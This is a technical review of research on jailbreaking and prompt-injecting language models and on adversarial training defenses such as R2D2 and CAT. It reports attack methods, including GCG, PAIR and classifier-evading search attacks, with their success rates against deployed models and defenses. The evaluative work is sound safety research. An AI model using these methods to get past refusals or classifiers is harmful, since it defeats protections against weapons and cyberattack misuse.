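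The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also got past GPT-5's input classifier. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), it evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of queries across three Claude models, while reducing the models' capabilities by less than 5%. Because the attack uses the classifier's flags as feedback, it should generate flagged queries that a provider could notice by monitoring accounts.

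### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The broadest test of these assumptions is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which defined three access settings: white-box, black-box with logits, and generation only. In all three, they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all.

They used four families of attack, which share a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the search:

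- The gradient attack was a version of GCG.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks. In each session it had five tries, seeing the target's response and a score after each one.
- The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising candidates, with a second model giving feedback and up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

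Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, target jailbreaks; the other ten target prompt injection. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks with tools. Where the table lists two percentages, they are the search attack's success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, in that order, as the underlying model.

| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
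|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreaks** | | | |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model's internal representations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| **Prompt injection** | | | |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 99%, 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95%, 69% |
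| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% (its own model) |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search | 90%, 81% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search | 94%, 75% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71%, 49% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | 90%, 56% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
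| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 89%, 71% |

The finding that attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most defenses depends partly on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded less than 90% of the time against every defense, but it also succeeded only 75% of the time with no defense. Much of the resistance therefore came from the model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a researcher who used only that attack could credit almost any added defense with perfect protection.

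On the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both human contestants and the search attack attempted, the contestants as a group succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the group because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Of the three contestants who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest did not test jailbreaks, so the result may not apply to them.

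These results suggest that more access to a model does not necessarily make an attack stronger. Nasr and colleagues say that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks, including those that use gradients. They made a direct comparison with gradients only on RPO, where 96% against 98% is effectively a tie. The winning attack also used more than text, since its score included the probability of the reply the attacker wanted. The search attack on the detectors had access to their confidence scores. Stronger support comes from the token search by Chen, Wei and colleagues, which worked better without gradients than with them, and from the boundary-point attack, which needed only one bit of information per query.

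In all of these comparisons, however, the attackers differed in what they could observe, and all of them submitted text. Gradients help such an attacker search for a prompt, but unlike control of the embeddings, activations or weights, they don't enlarge the set of possible attacks. So a finding that people beat GCG is no reason to think that weight access adds little.

### Deployed models in 2026

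The most systematic public comparison of models in commercial use is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on July 29 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers assembled attacks from 67 published or adapted techniques and sent them through the companies' APIs. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

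A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons. An answer counted as a success only if it was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. To save money, the testers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and used the full set only for those that passed both rounds. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human labelers identified and marked about 2% of the failures as successes, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

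| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost estimates assume an attacker who tries combinations in random order, drops the weak ones after a quick screen and stops at the first that proves reliable. In lightly adapted notation, the expected cost is

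$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \cdot \big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \cdot \frac{|V|}{\sum_{v} w_v} \cdot r$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1 = 8$ is the number of requests in the screen, $\bar{s}$ is the average chance of passing the screen, and $K = 103$ is the number of requests needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. The set $V$ contains the combinations tested, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both stages. The factor $r \ge 1$ raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

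If no combination works, the sum of the $w_v$ approaches zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with about 3, based on a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random draws contain no success, the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 combinations. This gives a minimum cost for the two models on which no combination worked, and the cost differs more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models.

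That minimum applies only to someone drawing from the same pool with FAR.AI's tools. The testers left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including GCG and boundary-point jailbreaking, because they were too expensive. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, which are those where the leaderboard shows zero.

Another reason for caution about Claude Fable 5's score of zero is that FAR.AI tested the model soon after a known jailbreak had been addressed. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored public access on July 1, once the problem had been addressed, and FAR.AI ran its test in the week of July 13.

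Newer models still fail occasionally. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker about even odds of at least one success in 49 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may fail every time and a capable attacker learns from failures, so the number of tries needed could be much higher or lower.

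These API tests don't show whether a hosted model resisted because of its training or because of a safeguard around it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to layered defenses that the companies had refined for more than a year, so it is risky to infer anything about the underlying models from the two zeros.

Tests of open models avoid part of this problem. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked without modification. Attackers did not need gradients or fine-tuning, so testing weight-level attacks would have added little to the assessment of that model's security in practice.

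Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December, tests each model the way people can access it. It evaluates closed models through their makers' endpoints and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This reflects the difference in access better than running every model behind an API, but it means that scores for closed and open models measure different things. The index still measures refusals, and someone with the open weights could first fine-tune the model to refuse less.

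## Training against optimized token strings

The most direct version of adversarial training trains the model on the strings that a token-level attack finds. The model may learn to refuse a harmful request however someone phrases it, or it may learn to refuse only when the prompt contains a string of that kind.

### How R2D2 works

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) alongside their benchmark. They trained against GCG because it was the most effective attack they had found on robust models such as Llama 2. Running GCG in full was too slow, since a single string took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model with an A100 GPU. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a target reply that agrees to the harmful request, and continues improving them as the model changes. Training runs for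 500 rounds:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each one against the current model, to make its target reply more likely.
3. Update the model's weights to resist the improved prompts.
4. After every 50 rounds, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The weight update minimizes the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

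Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ its target reply, $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal, and $f_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to a reply. The away loss is about 2.3 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, and about 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. Once the target has become unlikely, the away loss has little effect, but the toward loss keeps training the model to refuse. The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness.

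The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for all 4,000 prompts used in the updates would have taken about 1,300. This saved compute but made the training attacks weaker. Each place in the pool received about 111 GCG steps on average over the run, often split between several prompts, versus around 500 in a full search. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that later methods moved to embedding-level training because token attacks take so much compute to generate.

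### What R2D2 withstands

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) includes the widest test of R2D2, which it uses as a baseline for its own defense. The paper compares R2D2 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, a model with ordinary refusal training.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | ASR, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | ASR, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% |
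| Human-written templates | Text | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| PAIR | Text | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer | Text, prepared on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| AutoDAN | Text, searched with loss values | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| GCG | Tokens, searched with gradients | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | Start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Embedding attack | Input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% |
| Refusal-direction attack | Activations | 73.7% | 30.7% |

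R2D2 did best against the attack it had trained on, and it also resisted human-written templates and AutoDAN, which starts from such templates and evolves them. It did much worse against prompts written by another language model, even the TAP-Transfer prompts, which TAP develops against GPT-4 rather than R2D2 in HarmBench's version of the attack.

The 7.8% success rate measures only R2D2's resistance to GCG. Every PAIR or TAP prompt is itself a string of tokens, so a token-level attacker could submit any of them, and R2D2's worst-case success rate at the token level must be at least 68.7%. The results therefore don't show strong token-level robustness that failed to transfer to text. Plain requests also succeeded more than twice as often as GCG, and an attacker who can add a GCG string can also leave it out. A plausible explanation is that R2D2 learned to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse,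 in which case adding it weakens the attack.

The same reasoning applies to the embedding attack. The 46.3% figure underestimates the risk because an attacker with embedding access could also use the TAP-Transfer prompts. Schwinn and Geisler succeeded against circuit breakers with a better embedding search, which is another reason to suspect that this attack was weak.

The models in the two columns also differ in more than adversarial training. Mazeika and colleagues started from the Mistral 7B base model and used only supervised fine-tuning, while Mistral's own developers trained the comparison model with a different recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of R2D2. This matters particularly for prefilling, because R2D2's away and toward losses train how the model begins a reply, and in a prefilling attack the attacker writes that beginning. The drop from 95.0% to 46.9% might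 be real transfer, or it might come from the other differences in training.

Mazeika and colleagues offer a closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base model as R2D2. The comparison is still not controlled, because Zephyr also went through preference training aimed at helpfulness. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, GCG's success rate was 90.5% against Zephyr and 0.0% against R2D2. PAIR's rates were 70.0% and 57.5%, and TAP's were 83.0% and 76.5%. Both comparisons show a very large gain against GCG and a small one against fluent prompts.

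Part of the reason may be that GCG looks for tokens that make the model begin with a target reply, and R2D2's away loss trains the model not to begin with that same reply. PAIR can succeed however the answer begins. This can't be the full explanation, because an attack called Stochastic Few-Shot also selects its prompts by the probability of a target reply, yet it succeeded on 47.0% of the standard requests against R2D2. Its prompts are written by a language model, so the style of the text seems to matter as well as the attacker's objective.

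R2D2 was also weaker on HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text. It complied with 48.0% of them without any attack, and GCG again did worse, succeeding on 21.0%.

How much this training reduces a model's usefulness is uncertain. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation. Mazeika and colleagues reported a score of 6.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 on the same test, but Zou and colleagues reported 7.6, which makes the loss about three times as large.

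### Short training strings against long attack strings

The computation GCG needs also depends on how many tokens it searches for. Attackers can often do better with longer strings, but training on longer strings takes a developer more memory and time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the training length may need to grow only with the square root of the attack length. To cover strings four times as long, a developer would double the training length.

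They proved this for a much simpler system than a chat model. A single layer of linear attention receives $N$ examples of a linear relationship, each an input of dimension $d$ with its correct output, and has to predict the output for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited amount, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trained on $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and the attacker uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the expected worst-case error is at most

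$$\mathcal{O}\Big(d + d^2/N + N^2 r^4\Big), \qquad \text{where } r = \sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}\,\big/\,M_{\text{train}}$$

Only the last term depends on the two lengths, through the fourth power of the ratio $r$. Training at length 20 and testing at length 120 gives a ratio of about 0.55, the same as training at length 10 and testing at length 30.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Training starts from a particular set of weights and continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps.
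- It minimizes a formula that is always at least as large as the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyze.
- Neither $M_{\text{train}}$ nor $M_{\text{test}}$ grows faster than $N$.
- The limit on each shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$, to imitate a large but finite vocabulary.

The result shows how an upper bound grows but doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't imply that training on 20-token strings protects a real model against 400-token strings.

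Fu and colleagues tested the theory on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theory, but a rule without the square root, $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, could produce a strong correlation too. Training on 20-token strings cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token strings. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token strings.

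The pattern was less consistent against token searches that the models had not trained on. On Llama-3-8B, the ratio did not correlate with the success rate of GCQ, a heuristic search, and correlated only weakly with that of BEAST, a similar search. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalize well to unseen ones.

Protection against longer strings is different from robustness transfer between access levels. In the main experiment, the attacker has the same access and runs the same search in training and testing, but optimizes more tokens in testing. A defense could pass this test at every length and still fail against a perturbed embedding or a well-worded request.

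Fu and colleagues also tested PAIR, which shows the difference clearly. These are its success rates after training on strings of different lengths:

| Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Training on even the shortest strings gave substantial protection against PAIR, more than the R2D2 results would suggest. Each row compares versions of the same model, unlike the R2D2 results, so this is better evidence that training on token strings can help against fluent prompts. But longer strings added little or no protection, and PAIR still succeeded on about half of the requests to Vicuna. A developer could therefore keep improving a model against GCG without making it safer against PAIR.

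### Token swaps and injected text

Studies of chat models have to rely on a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by studying models that output a score: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's replies. An attack on such a model has a clear test of success, such as whether an irrelevant passage now ranks first.

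One of their attacks, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, much as GCG does. To train against it, they made a single round of swaps in each text and penalized the model if the altered text $x'$ scored higher than the original $x$:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. They then tested the models against HotFlip and against sentence injection, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up. HotFlip needs the model's gradients, but anyone who can edit the text can insert a sentence.

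| Model | Trained against | HotFlip success (average steps) | Sentence injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Nothing | 100% (16) | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Token swaps | 100% (18) | 30.2% |
| Retriever | Injected text | 100% (16) | 10.2% |
| Reranker | Nothing | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Token swaps | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Injected text | 100% (52) | 0.2% |
| Reward model | Nothing | 95.3% (94) | 2.33% |
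| Reward model | Token swaps | 68.3% (258) | 2.04% |
| Reward model | Injected text | 92.0% (142) | 0.03% |

The HotFlip success rates are high because the attacker could take up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each one, so the number of steps is often the better measure. Training on token swaps nearly tripled the steps needed against the reranker but did nothing to stop injected sentences. Training on injections nearly eliminated successful injections against the reranker but made it slightly easier to attack with token swaps. Robustness transferred partly in the reward model, where training on injections also slowed HotFlip.

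When Tamber and colleagues combined these two kinds of training with training on typing errors and on perturbed embeddings, the reranker resisted both attacks better than the untrained version. Injections succeeded 0.32% of the time, and HotFlip needed 151 steps on average. The defenses were therefore compatible, but the developer had to train against each kind of attack.

The models are closely related to chat models. The reranker started from Qwen3-0.6B and the reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a new final layer that produces a score. But inserting an irrelevant sentence to raise a score has little in common with getting a model to explain how to make a weapon, and it is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak. The training was also weaker than R2D2's because it used one round of swaps instead of a continuing search. The study supports a general caution about training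 on one kind of edit, but it doesn't show how much protection to expect against jailbreaks. The PAIR results on R2D2, Vicuna and Qwen are more direct evidence of that.

### From an open model to a closed one

Attackers who can only send text to a closed model can still benefit from gradients by using a GCG string optimized on an open model. The string is more likely to transfer if they optimize it on several open models and several harmful requests at once.

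Mazeika and colleagues did this with two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models, then tried the strings on the closed models of 2023. These are the success rates on HarmBench's standard requests:

| Closed model | Plain request | Borrowed GCG string | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 38.5% |
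| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 35.6% |

The strings helped on every model, but sometimes only slightly. PAIR, which needs no gradients, did better on all but one, so querying the target and revising the prompt usually helped more than having gradients from a different model. The Claude and Gemini services had filters that the testers could not remove, so their low attack success rates may not reflect the models themselves.

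How often the same strings worked depended heavily on the target model. They succeeded on only 16.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models used to create them, but on 45.6% of requests to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of these closed models are long out of date. In Luo and Han's more recent test on GPT-4o, borrowed GCG strings again brought only a modest gain over plain requests.

Attacks on a model's internal vectors are much harder to transfer between models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on the input, such as text, from attacks on a model's representations, in which they include embeddings. They explain the difference with two models that give identical outputs but store information differently. The first stores two features in the order $(h_1, h_2)$, the second stores them in the order $(h_2, h_1)$, and both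 output $h_1$. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

In general, let the first model compute $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input, and let the second use a rotated version of that representation. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If $Q$ is random and $\delta$ is the best attack of a given size on the first model, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

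$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is around 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. Real models don't differ by a random rotation alone, so this illustrates the mechanism without predicting actual rates.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on three kinds of model. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the images worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the ones attacked, while changes to the internal layers mostly failed to transfer, with some success at the first layer. For language models, they optimized 80 embedding vectors on one model and inserted them into others that used vectors of the same size. These attacks rarely made the other models more harmful.

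They relied on earlier GCG results instead of running a matching text attack on the same language models, but they did run one on 16 models that accept both images and text. They optimized strings on two of these models at a time and tested them on the other 14, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared the same underlying language model.

Representation attacks failed to transfer, with two exceptions. Embedding attacks transferred well among 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, saved while fine-tuning it on three datasets. Attacks on image representations also transferred if the attacker optimized them at the point where image information enters the language model. Gupta and colleagues attribute both exceptions to similar internal geometry. In the fine-tuned Llama models, the average cosine similarity between corresponding activations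 was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure was less informative because some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99, about the same as the fine-tuned ones. The embedding attacks also varied greatly between runs, even on the model they were optimized for, which makes their failures on other models harder to interpret.

The exception for fine-tuned models matters most when a company builds a private model from a public one. An attacker could develop an embedding attack on the public model but would still need a way to feed vectors into the private one, which a text-only API does not provide.

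## Training against perturbed embeddings

R2D2 uses most of its computation to search for tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided that search with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which changes the prompt's embeddings directly. The attack follows gradients, so it takes only ten steps. But the perturbed embeddings no longer match any text, so it is an open question whether the trained model will also resist attacks made of real words.

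### How CAT works

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a reply $\hat{y}$ that complies with it, and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." For each example, CAT first looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ of the request's embeddings that makes the harmful reply more likely. In lightly adapted notation, one step of this inner search is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta)\big)\Big)$$

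where $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a reply and $\eta$ is the step size. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ enforces the radius: if the perturbation of any token has grown longer than $\epsilon$, it shortens it to $\epsilon$. The paper's list of settings shows a radius of 0.3 for two of the CAT runs, larger than the 0.05 to 0.1 given in its main text.

CAT then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model's weights to reduce three losses:

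$$\min_\theta \;\; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

These losses serve the same purposes as R2D2's. In the utility loss, $x_u$ is a harmless request and $y_u$ is its answer. CAT uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one and gives the utility loss twice the weight of each of the other losses.

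R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-f)$, levels off once the harmful reply is unlikely. CAT's keeps falling, and drops as much when the reply's probability goes from 1% to 0.01% as when it goes from 100% to 1%. In early experiments, CAT's loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cutoffs beyond which further improvement barely lowers the loss. They also tried R2D2's away loss but found no setting that made the model both robust and useful.

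CAT needs much less compute than R2D2, though estimates of the difference vary. Xhonneux and colleagues counted at least 299 times fewer passes through the model for CAT. They assumed that R2D2 trained on 2,000 batches of 32 attack prompts, 16 times as many prompts as in the 500 rounds of eight described earlier. They also timed a single weight update, which took about 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, a ratio of about 490. The difference over a whole training run appears much smaller. *MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, reports about 13 GPU-hours for CAT on a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 for R2D2.

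### The preference-based variant

Xhonneux and colleagues also introduced CAPO (Continuous-Adversarial Preference Optimization), which needs no harmless training data. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one reply over another while comparing it with a frozen copy of the original model. CAPO measures how far the preference for refusal has shifted:

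$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model. Training minimizes $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, the loss from IPO, a variant of DPO. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, which means the trained model under attack should favor refusal over the harmful reply about 7.4 times as much as the original model did without an attack. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds the target, which discourages the model from drifting into constant refusal.

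The original model sees the request without the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed its input as well, training with DPO became unstable.

### Results on real text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested four small open models on the first 40 requests of HarmBench's test set, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
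|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on every model, even though it trained none of them on adversarial token strings. It protected less reliably against PAIR, with a large gain on Zephyr, a small one on Mistral and none on Phi-3.

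A control experiment suggests that the perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but left out the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points when they included it. Training with a single attack step lowered the rate by 62.5 points, so a more thorough inner search brought no clear benefit in this case.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack as a proxy for GCG because it takes less compute. The p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, all of them versions of Gemma. The correlation also leaves out PAIR, where transfer was weakest.

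Some models had learned the style of the training requests as well as their content. Most harmful requests in the training data are commands, and R2D2 refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" while answering politely worded requests, including harmful ones. Of 40 harmless commands, R2D2 answered 42.5%, the CAT version of Phi-3 answered 65%, and the CAT versions of Gemma and Mistral answered all of them. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench's requests politely, the attack success rate was 15.0% on Mistral with CAT and 42.5% without it. On Gemma with CAPO, it rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests.

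### The replication on six models

Fu and Wang repeated CAT on six chat models with a radius of 0.05, using 100 harmful requests and trying each attack prompt five times. They also measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to harmless instructions over those of an older reference model, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
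|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.86% → 36.66% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 90.96% → 15.76% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.70% → 67.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 85.99% → 45.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.14% → 77.07% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 63.96% → 41.75% |

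Both attacks became less successful on all six models. The weakest result was on Llama-2, where the success rate of BEAST, another token search, fell only from 18.2% to 17.2% and that of the GCQ search rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit in their own CAT run on Llama-2, where GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests, the same rate as on the undefended model.

Mistral's low attack success rates may partly reflect its loss of usefulness, because a model that answers everything badly will also answer harmful requests badly. Qwen2.5's results are better evidence of transfer, since GCG's success fell by about 50 points while the win rate fell by 14.

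Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. In the original CAT experiments, Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.3 to 50.7. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that put a model into conversation mode, and a model may refuse far more often with it. When the template was used, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before CAT and 217 afterwards, while R2D2 refused 308.

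Results for PAIR also differ a lot between studies. After CAT, PAIR's success rate on Mistral was 77.5% in the original experiments but 12.2% in the replication, which used a later version of Mistral and damaged it more. On the released CAT version of Zephyr, PAIR's success rate was 10.0% in the CAT developers' test and 42.5% when *MIXAT* tested the model on a slightly different set of 40 requests. Since PAIR depends on how well another language model searches for prompts, the lower figure in each comparison may reflect a weaker search.

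### A theorem about a simpler model

Fu and Wang also tried to explain why perturbing embeddings should help against text attacks. They added an embedding matrix $W$ to the linear-attention model from the earlier theorem on short and long attack strings. The model again predicts an output from $N$ examples, and $W$ converts each input from $d_0$ coordinates to $d$ coordinates.

In training, the attacker shifts each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$ each, before $W$ converts them. The expected worst-case error in the test is at most

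$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a fixed $W$, a larger training radius $\epsilon$ increases the denominator and lowers the bound. According to the theorem, this is why training on perturbed embeddings protects against changes to the input.

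The bound also depends on the singular values, and is lowest when no direction is stretched far more or far less than the others. If we ignore the factor that contains $M$ and $\rho$, two singular values of 1 give a fraction of 2 without adversarial training and 1 when $\epsilon = 1$. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5 instead, the fraction is 257 without adversarial training and about 15 when $\epsilon = 1$.

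The proof relies on the same kinds of assumptions as the earlier theorem about starting weights, training steps and the loss. It also requires $d \le d_0$. Chat models satisfy a version of this condition if every token in the vocabulary counts as an input coordinate, since vocabularies usually have many more tokens than embeddings have dimensions.

Even if the analogy with chat models holds, there are several reasons why the theorem explains less than it may seem to:

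- It limits the error from above, so a lower bound on paper does not prove that the actual error fell.
- $W$ is itself a product of training. Changing $\epsilon$ may change the singular values too, and the bound does not show how.
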